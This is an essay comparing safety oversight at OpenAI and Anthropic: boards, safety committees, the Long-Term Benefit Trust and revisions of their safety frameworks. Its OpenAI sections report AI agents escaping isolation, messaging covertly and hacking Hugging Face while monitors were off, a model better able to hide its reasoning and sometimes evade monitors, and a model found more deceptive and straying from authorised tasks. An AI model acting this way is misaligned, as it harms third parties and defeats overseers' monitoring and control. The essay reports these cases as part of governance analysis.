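In an interview for Gioino's *Harvard Law* (2026), the legal scholar Jesse Fried argued that OpenAI's directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while the directors and many researchers who worried most about safety left. Fried and fellow legal scholar Idan Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, on social questions. In 2021 those directors refused to renew an Israeli licence. Unilever responded by giving the licensee permanent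 rights, and later spun off its ice cream business.

In both cases, a company's owners or staff bypassed directors whom they couldn't remove. These cases leave unclear whether OpenAI would have been safer if its directors had done nothing, since some of the researchers might have left anyway.

The dismissal probably failed within five days because it was badly executed, but the threat of employees leaving would have made even a well-prepared one a gamble. Dismissing a popular founder is also one of the hardest things a board can attempt. Few employees would have resigned over a one-month delay to one model. The directors never tried to delay a release, and they could hardly have delayed releases they did not know about.

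### How the two bodies compare

OpenAI's three outside directors were probably more independent than anyone on the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). They did not work for the company, and investors could not remove them. The DSB belonged to OpenAI and Microsoft, which both wanted to sell the models it reviewed.

The Deployment Safety Board's approval was formally required, yet Microsoft went ahead with a deployment in India without it, and neither company has described any consequence. The OpenAI directors' decision to dismiss Altman was legally final, and no court or shareholder overruled it. The directors reversed it themselves because the company would otherwise have lost its staff.

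Both bodies depended on the people they oversaw for information. The DSB received detailed documents about the models that staff submitted, but it had no evident way to find a test that nobody had submitted. The directors, who had even less information, relied on Altman's reports and learned what those reports left out through chance conversations and social media.

The DSB rested on an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, and the two companies could end it without telling anyone. The nonprofit board survived, but most of the directors who had used its power lost their seats. A month later, OpenAI published a safety plan that let executives decide on releases and gave the board explicit power to reverse those decisions, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). But two of the three directors who then held that power had joined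 under the deal that brought Altman back.

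## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) consists of directors of the nonprofit that controls the company, and it can delay or halt the release of a model. In October 2025 OpenAI made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware about the committee's powers, so it can't let the SSC lapse without announcing it, as it may have done with the Deployment Safety Board. The SSC has formally asked for a delay at least twice. But managers seem to have made most of the known decisions to slow down or stop work in 2026, and outsiders can rarely tell what part the committee played.

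### From an advisory committee to an independent one

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team. Both announced in mid-May 2024 that they were leaving the company, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

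On 28 May, less than two weeks later, OpenAI's board created the SSC. OpenAI (2024) named four directors as members: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, the chief executive. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June. Five technical managers also belonged, including the heads of preparedness, safety systems and security. The committee's first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes within 90 days, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was therefore helping to review practices he was responsible for, and he also sat on the board that received the results.

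The review led OpenAI to restructure the committee in September 2024. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed, while Altman, Taylor and the managers left. The new SSC, "along with the full board", could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Altman was still on the full board, so the separation from management was only partial. The committee had also reviewed the safety tests of the o1 model, the first version of which OpenAI released on 12 September, three days before the directors signed the document that sets out the committee's present powers.

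### What the attorneys general obtained

State attorneys general supervise charities, including OpenAI's nonprofit. OpenAI's original plan to restructure its commercial arm would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California both examined the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and in October 2025 both officials agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

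Four of those in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) matter most for safety, and Delaware obtained similar ones:

- On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the SSC's members must consider only the mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit. It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
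- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend every meeting of the company's board. Within a year, at least one more director had to sit only on the nonprofit's board.

The mission-only rule is strict, but it applies to directors and does not mention the executives who, under OpenAI's procedures, make the release decision first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by staff of two advocacy groups, points out that OpenAI has also not explained publicly what counts as a safety or security issue. A launch date, for instance, could be a commercial or a safety question, and directors may consider revenue only if the question is commercial.

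The SSC's approval right also differs from its power to halt releases. Under an approval right, a release waits until the committee agrees, whereas under a power to halt alone, the company may go ahead until the committee notices a problem and acts. The Columbia investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to have the power to approve waivers. OpenAI's agreement with California contains both powers, but the contract that would show how the approval right works is not public.

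### How a release decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses dangers that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model rated "High" in one of these areas would significantly increase an existing danger, so it needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model would create a new kind of danger and also needs safeguards during development.

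A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different departments.
2. The advisory group decides whether the model has reached High or Critical. It can first ask for deeper research, such as trials by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached either level, staff write a second report on how it could cause severe harm, what protects against each danger, and how much risk remains.
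4. The advisory group recommends release, asks for more testing, or recommends stronger safeguards or different release conditions.
5. OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the recommendation.
6. The SSC oversees their decision. Under the agreements with the attorneys general, it can require more safeguards or stop the release.

The advisory group also has the final say on whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. That is an improvement on the Deployment Safety Board, which nearly missed a model because of a remark about legal advice. But the group has no veto, and its members all work for OpenAI. The framework also requires the group's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing severe risks.

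One clause lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. Among other conditions, OpenAI must announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. These limits are sensible, but OpenAI's own staff would judge whether the company had met them, just after a rival had released a powerful model.

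The advisory group's decisions are limited by the quality of the reports it receives. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed.

### Two frameworks with different legal force

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with California's new AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

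| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest harm covered | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI self-improvement | These, plus nuclear and radiological weapons, manipulation of the public and wider loss of control |
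| Models | Includes important models used only inside OpenAI | Mainly models released to the public |
| Most dangerous level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No matching promise to halt |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will arrange it if it thinks a release warrants it and testers are available | OpenAI may seek outside input |

The newer framework covers more kinds of harm, and smaller ones, but OpenAI promises to do less about them. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older framework and warns that OpenAI may treat the newer one as its real standard, because California can penalise the company for breaking it.

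OpenAI (2026) had already addressed this when it published the document, saying that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the new rules as meeting baseline legal requirements, which the company's own practices sometimes exceed. This division is reasonable, and most companies avoid turning voluntary standards into legal duties. But it means that OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model is in the document that California can't enforce under its AI law, which leaves the SSC as the main body that could hold the company to the promise.

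### Who slowed or stopped the models

The public record contains five main episodes, and only for the first is it clear that the SSC took the initiative.

| Decision | Who described or announced it | The SSC's part |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal delays, before May 2026 | The SSC's chair | Asked for them |
| Two-week pause in some training, summer 2026 | The company | Unknown, though OpenAI gave it oversight of the investigation into the incident behind the pause |
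| Slowing and then releasing Astra, August and September 2026 | The company | Unknown |
| Second pause in training, September 2026 | The company | Unknown |
| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI's safety chief | Unknown |

Kolter described the two delays in May 2026, when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back.

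His testimony, given under oath, is the best evidence that the SSC affects releases, but he did not say which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The lack of resistance could mean that managers respect the SSC, or that it has never asked them to give up much. NASA's technical authorities also met little resistance on most decisions, and the weakness in their veto showed only when the administrator wanted to launch.

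### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the systems meant to isolate them and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had reduced the models' usual safeguards because it was measuring how well they could hack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

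Not For Private Gain compiled a timeline of warning signs over the previous two months from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. Agents that should have been unable to communicate began exchanging messages on 12 May, and staff noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, employees responding to suspicious activity traced it to the hacking tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later.

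About 700 agents then took part in the attack, stealing passwords and other credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. It later admitted that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning had not been running on these tests.

The advice of 27 June resembles the reasoning of Boeing's employees about MCAS, who found no broken requirement and carried on.

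OpenAI has said that the SSC would oversee its investigation. It has not said whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs in May and June. No release was pending, so the usual review would not have brought those signs to the committee's attention. The agreements with the attorneys general give the SSC oversight of model development as well as deployment, but the only specific stopping power they mention is the power to halt a release. Halting a release would not prevent a model from doing damage while its developer is still testing it.

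OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident. Its automated monitors should now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the training or test immediately.

This is probably the best safety rule OpenAI adopted in 2026. Thiokol's engineers had to prove that Challenger's boosters would fail, whereas OpenAI's staff must now stop unless they can show that nothing is wrong. It also works without the SSC, which could hardly meet within half an hour. But it depends on the monitors, which can miss things or, as in July, not be running.

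### How OpenAI cleared Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company slowed the model's development and voluntarily told the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first for any model, and concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests without its normal safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests where people tried to trick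 it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Astra was harder to monitor than Sol because it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When researchers instructed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI therefore had to decide whether Astra's better behaviour in tests made up for being less able to check its behaviour later. A committee that is allowed to consider only OpenAI's mission should be well placed to make that judgement.

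Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the conclusion to "we", and neither it nor the release announcement mentions the SSC or the Safety Advisory Group. Under the framework, the advisory group should have made a recommendation and OpenAI's leaders should have accepted it. The SSC may then have formally approved the release or simply not objected.

OpenAI also seems to have departed from its own framework. It had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for such models, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not made the update when it rated Astra Critical, although the company had announced in August that it would. Meanwhile, OpenAI had paused some training and continued smaller work under stricter controls. On 28 August it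 restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra.

In OpenAI's favour, it held back an important product for several weeks, and its new safeguards were substantial. But during those same weeks, with a launch waiting, it both worked out what a Critical model needed and decided that Astra met that standard. NASA had set its limits for O-ring erosion just as late.

### A second pause and a shelved model

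On 20 September another OpenAI model escaped a restricted training environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connects the pause with agents that had probed government websites in unexpected ways.

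OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. Reuters reported her explanation on 28 September, along with a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

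This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's internal process can stop a product. The company gave up a planned release because of its own test results, soon after two public embarrassments and while competitors were releasing models. Jain is a manager, and no public account credits the SSC with the decision. The committee may still have influenced it, because managers have less reason to submit a model that they expect the committee to reject. This makes it hard to judge the SSC by how many models it rejects.

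Public statements about restraint have continued to come from OpenAI's executives. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* under their own names and the company's, arguing for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people.

### Do the critics' complaints still hold?

In early September, *Not For Private Gain* argued that the SSC was too weak for its job because its members were part-time, it had no known staff, and most of the nonprofit's directors also ran the company's board.

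The members have other work. When the SSC took its present form, for example, Kolter ran a university department and D'Angelo ran Quora. This is normal for outside directors, but in the summer of 2026 the committee had to follow a break-in, a new class of model and a pause in training within about two months.

The nonprofit's lack of staff is a more serious problem. It had hired people to give away money but, as far as the public knew, nobody to help oversee the company. During the Musk trial, a lawyer asked Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

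Taylor's answer is the nearest thing to a reply from OpenAI, and it makes some sense. The company has the experts, and a second research department inside the nonprofit would duplicate their work. But the SSC still needs someone to help it find the gaps in what those experts tell it. Without that help, the committee is as dependent on the company as NASA's safety staff were on the shuttle programme in 2003.

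The SSC could get its own staff if the nonprofit wanted it to. Under the agreement with California, the company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee has no staff of its own, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit hasn't insisted.

The overlap between the boards may explain why. In early September, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also sit on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who each run a business that is a significant OpenAI customer, had joined both boards in July. Sharing directors makes another fight like the one in November 2023 less likely, but it also means that largely the same people run the company's board and supervise it. OpenAI did not respond when the news site CalMatters asked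 in 2025 how it would protect the nonprofit's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

On 9 September, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He is a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the main method of training chatbots on human feedback. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 per cent within a year and 15 per cent within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge the company by results they can verify from outside.

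Few companies appoint a director who describes their work in these terms. Christiano can also question technical evidence in detail, which would be harder for a lawyer or a retired general.

Christiano's appointment probably also resolves one of the critics' complaints, that OpenAI still had no second director serving only on the nonprofit's board as the late October deadline approached. If he has no seat on the company's board, OpenAI met Delaware's condition about seven weeks early. California's version requires a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, though this may just be loose drafting.

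The other complaints largely still apply. Adding another expert did not give the committee a staff, and most of the directors he joined still served on both boards.

### How much the committee can do

The SSC is more independent than the Deployment Safety Board was, because its members are not OpenAI employees and are not allowed to consider profit when they make safety decisions. But the nonprofit's board, which includes Altman, created the committee and defines its authority. Except for Kolter and probably Christiano, the board's directors also have duties to the company.

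The committee's veto looks strong on paper because nothing in the agreements allows the chief executive or the company's board to overrule it. The nonprofit's full board might be able to, since the 2024 arrangement gave that board and the committee shared power over releases. There is no public record of the SSC testing its veto by refusing a release that OpenAI's leaders were determined to make.

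The committee has good formal access to information, but how well this works in practice is uncertain. Kolter receives everything the company's directors receive, along with any additional information they get about safety and security. In June 2026, however, OpenAI's leaders would have had trouble telling him what their agents were doing, because the staff closest to the problem had not understood it. The committee therefore needs sources other than management. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed that autumn, addressed their protest, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, partly to the SSC. Outside assessors began working inside the company in November, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

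The SSC would be harder to abolish than most of the bodies described so far. OpenAI can't end its agreement with California without the state's written consent, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The nonprofit must also tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority.

The SSC depends on the nonprofit's control of the company, which would be easier to weaken. The nonprofit appoints the company's directors through a special class of shares, and its board may give those shares up. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, which would bring in many new investors with an interest in faster releases. The nonprofit would have to give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a reduction in its shares' rights. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to review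 such a transaction, but the agreement provides no such money for checking whether the SSC was right to allow a model's release.

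## Anthropic's scaling officer, trust and board committee

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, leaves its main safety decisions to two executives, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is responsible for carrying out the company's safety framework. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, elects most of the directors, and the board has a safety and risk committee. No charity ever controlled Anthropic, so it did not have to negotiate these arrangements with attorneys general as OpenAI did. It has changed its safety framework eight times since 2023, which gives some evidence of how long such rules last.

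### What the Responsible Scaling Officer does

Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It deals with catastrophic risks, including help with chemical and biological weapons and AI systems that sabotage their developer's work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the RSO's duties are to:

- propose updates to the policy
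- approve decisions to develop or deploy models, based on the company's risk assessments
- check major contracts against the policy
- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether it devotes enough resources to it
- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- decide how to interpret and apply the policy

The same person therefore helps to write the rules, decides what they mean, approves models under them and hears complaints about breaches. The US Navy divides those jobs for its submarines between a technical authority and a separate safety and quality office.

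Two of Anthropic's seven co-founders have held the post. Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. The current policy does not name the officer or specify who appoints and can dismiss them.

Choosing a co-founder has some merit. A founder can refuse the chief executive without fearing for their career, whereas Boeing's delegated engineers worried about salaries and layoffs when they refused to sign. But a founder also has a great deal to gain from a release. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million shares. Those were worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November 2026, soon after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which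 weakens the personal motive, but they would still have billions of dollars at stake, along with a company they have spent years building.

### How a risk report gets approved

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a risk report, in which it states how dangerous it judges its models to be and why it is going ahead with them. The report goes through these steps:

1. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft.
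2. Other employees look for weaknesses in it. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too.
3. The chief executive and the RSO receive the draft together with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is good enough and what the company will do about developing and deploying the models.
4. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

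Sending the criticism with the report is a good rule because it lets the directors read the kind of objection that never reached the top of NASA before Challenger's last launch. But the directors read it after the decision. The policy also has no rule for disagreements between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

A risk report covers models that are already in public use and is not a launch approval, so a model can be on sale for months before a report covers it. If a new model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish a separate analysis when it releases the model. For a model that only its own staff use, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. The RSO approves releases, and the RSP does not require the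 board or the trust to agree.

### When the board and the trust must agree

The exception concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. A developer might admit that its model is dangerous but argue that it adds little danger, because competitors' models already pose similar risks. If that argument plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report.

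Anthropic put this check in a sensible place. A company in a race will be tempted to argue that stopping is pointless because others would carry on, and the two executives who feel the competitive pressure most directly can't accept that argument on their own.

However, someone has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and the RSO interprets the policy. If the chief executive and the RSO conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, they need no one else's approval. This gives them a reason to judge the risk low, and the trust has a veto only if they judge it high. To close this gap, the trustees would have to decide for themselves when their approval is needed, much as the Columbia investigators wanted NASA's technical authority to decide what counts as an anomaly.

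### The trustees and their powers

According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by lawyers who helped design the trust, the founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and wanted people other than investors to choose most of the board. The trust gained that power in stages, and since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of the seven directors (Zinner, *Anthropic After the IPO*, 2026).

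The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. They must notify the board's nominating committee before making an appointment, and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The notice gives management a chance to argue against a candidate, but not the power to veto one.

Four of the five places were full when Anthropic filed its final prospectus in November:

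- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security, joined in October

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its share sale, lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), discussing the first version of the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, called the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", which seems right. Stubbs can probably follow a technical argument well, but Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's committee, has spent his career on AI safety.

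Sources disagree about how much the trustees can do. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic stated in its filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. These descriptions can both be true if the trust can stop decisions only in special cases, such as under the marginal-risk rule. Outside those cases, the trust acts through the directors it elects.

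The trust does get some information early. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says the charter in force before the share sale required Anthropic to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. That would give the trust's directors time to intervene. The RSP commits Anthropic to brief the trustees regularly on training, tests and safeguards, but sets no notice period before an ordinary launch.

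In April 2026, version 3.2 of the RSP gave the trustees the power to require an outside review of any risk report and to approve or reject Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers. The approval power is an improvement because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so they too normally comment after the executives have decided.

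#### A majority with an empty chair

For more than four months of 2026, the trust lacked its board majority in practice. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, as loops noted. That left three directors elected by the trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three elected by shareholders (chief executive Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). Under the charter, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so the trust's three directors could have lost a vote on a safety question even if they voted together.

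The trustees still had this power but had not filled the seat. They may have had good reasons, since few qualified people are free of conflicts with a company that does business almost everywhere. But an oversight body can lose influence through a vacancy as easily as through a change in the rules. Zinner also reports that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If that approval must come from someone outside the trust, the trust can fill only three of the seven board seats by itself.

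### The founders' share, and who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's share sale raised the question of "who actually gets to say no" when profit and safety conflict (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The company split its voting power among several classes of shares.

| Share class | Holder | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
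| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote, including the other directors |
| Class A | The public, founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9 per cent |
| Class E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it |

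The founders' share has no claim on profits, and Anthropic can't dilute it by issuing more stock. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The share lapses once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg. McCandlish and Kaplan, the two people who have served as Responsible Scaling Officer, both belong to that company and so share control of the general vote.

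This arrangement keeps outside investors away from safety decisions. Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic's stock after the sale and Google owned 13.4 per cent, but neither can vote on general matters. Their influence comes from contracts. Several of Anthropic's shareholders also sell it chips or computing capacity, and some of its supplier agreements govern when it can draw on financing or what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Microsoft also had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but it helped bring Sam Altman back.

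Critics worry most that someone could overrule or abolish the trust. In 2024 *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently do so, and that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The charter contained no such mechanism when loops examined it, and converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. Loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

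The share sale seems to have moved the power to overrule the trust from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees can overrule it together, which would mean the founders can't do it alone. The employees' special shares are probably part of the mechanism.

Employees are a better safeguard than investors if they care about Anthropic's mission, and many joined because of it. But they may be a poor safeguard in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when even some employees who worried about safety backed Altman. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's employees could face a similar choice, and they would have votes as well as the threat to resign. Still, a written override procedure is better than one improvised over a weekend, because the trustees know in advance whose support they need.

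Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this structure to slow hostile takeovers.

### A safety committee of two

The board's safety and risk committee had two members in October 2026: Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. The trust appointed both. Narasimhan's experience is relevant because a drug company can't sell a medicine until a regulator accepts its evidence.

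The RSP refers only to the board as a whole and gives the committee no role in approving a model, a risk report or a change to the policy. In that respect, the committee looks more like the one Boeing's board created in 2019 than like OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. After the Delaware ruling on Boeing, having such a committee gives Anthropic's directors some legal protection. The committee could become important if its members use it to question staff directly before decisions, but they would have to start that practice themselves.

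### Eight changes to the rules

The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the RSP, and the board approves them "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees can object but can't block a change, except by persuading the directors they elect. Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record what changed. These are some of the main changes:

| Version | Change | Anthropic's explanation |
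|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Extended the interval for one kind of full testing from three months to six, and dropped a fixed safety margin between tested models and danger thresholds | Frequent tests left less time for thorough ones, and nobody could measure the margin reliably |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped a promise to define the next level's tests by the time it developed models at the current level | Dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels |
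| 2.2, May 2025 | No longer required one security standard to stop theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, so they added little to the risk |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Replaced the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards | One company pausing alone might make the world less safe |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Gave the trust its powers over outside review | None in the list of changes |
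| 3.4, July 2026 | Limited the guaranteed readership of fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Some details had become too sensitive to share so widely |

Each explanation is reasonable, but standards can also drift through a series of changes that each seem reasonable. The changes of 2024 are the clearest example. Anthropic (2026) still lists four ways in which it fell short of the first version on its page of policy updates. For instance, it finished one set of tests three days late and did not design another to establish the required safety margin. In both cases, it responded by loosening the rule. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it was probably right, but NASA also adjusted its limits to match how the O-rings were already performing.

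The timing of the 2025 change to the rules on insiders is also awkward. Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard.

Anthropic deserves credit for making all this easy to find. It reported its own lapses, and anyone can compare the versions. In its list of changes, Anthropic describes version 3.0 only as "a comprehensive rewrite", which is similar to Boeing's "Major Rewrite". Unlike Boeing, though, it also published its reasons.

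### From a promise to stop to a promise to explain

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, regardless of what competitors did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised the original policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

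Version 3.0 replaced the old promise with measures Anthropic plans to take whatever other companies do, and measures it thinks the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now publishes risk reports, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks, and a roadmap of safety goals against which it grades itself.

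Anthropic rewrote the policy as the old rules were becoming harder to satisfy. On 10 February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. It replaced the policy two weeks later. It must have begun drafting well before the determination, so the determination didn't cause the rewrite, but the company could see that its models were approaching the threshold.

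#### Anthropic's argument

The public faces the combined risk from all developers. If Anthropic paused development to build better safeguards and its competitors did not, the argument goes, dangerous models would still appear, the least careful developers would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence other developers. The world could then be less safe than if Anthropic had continued. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

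Anthropic did keep two promises to delay, which apply once a model is capable enough to accelerate AI research dramatically:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

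It also remains free to pause in other circumstances, as version 3.1 made explicit.

#### The case against it

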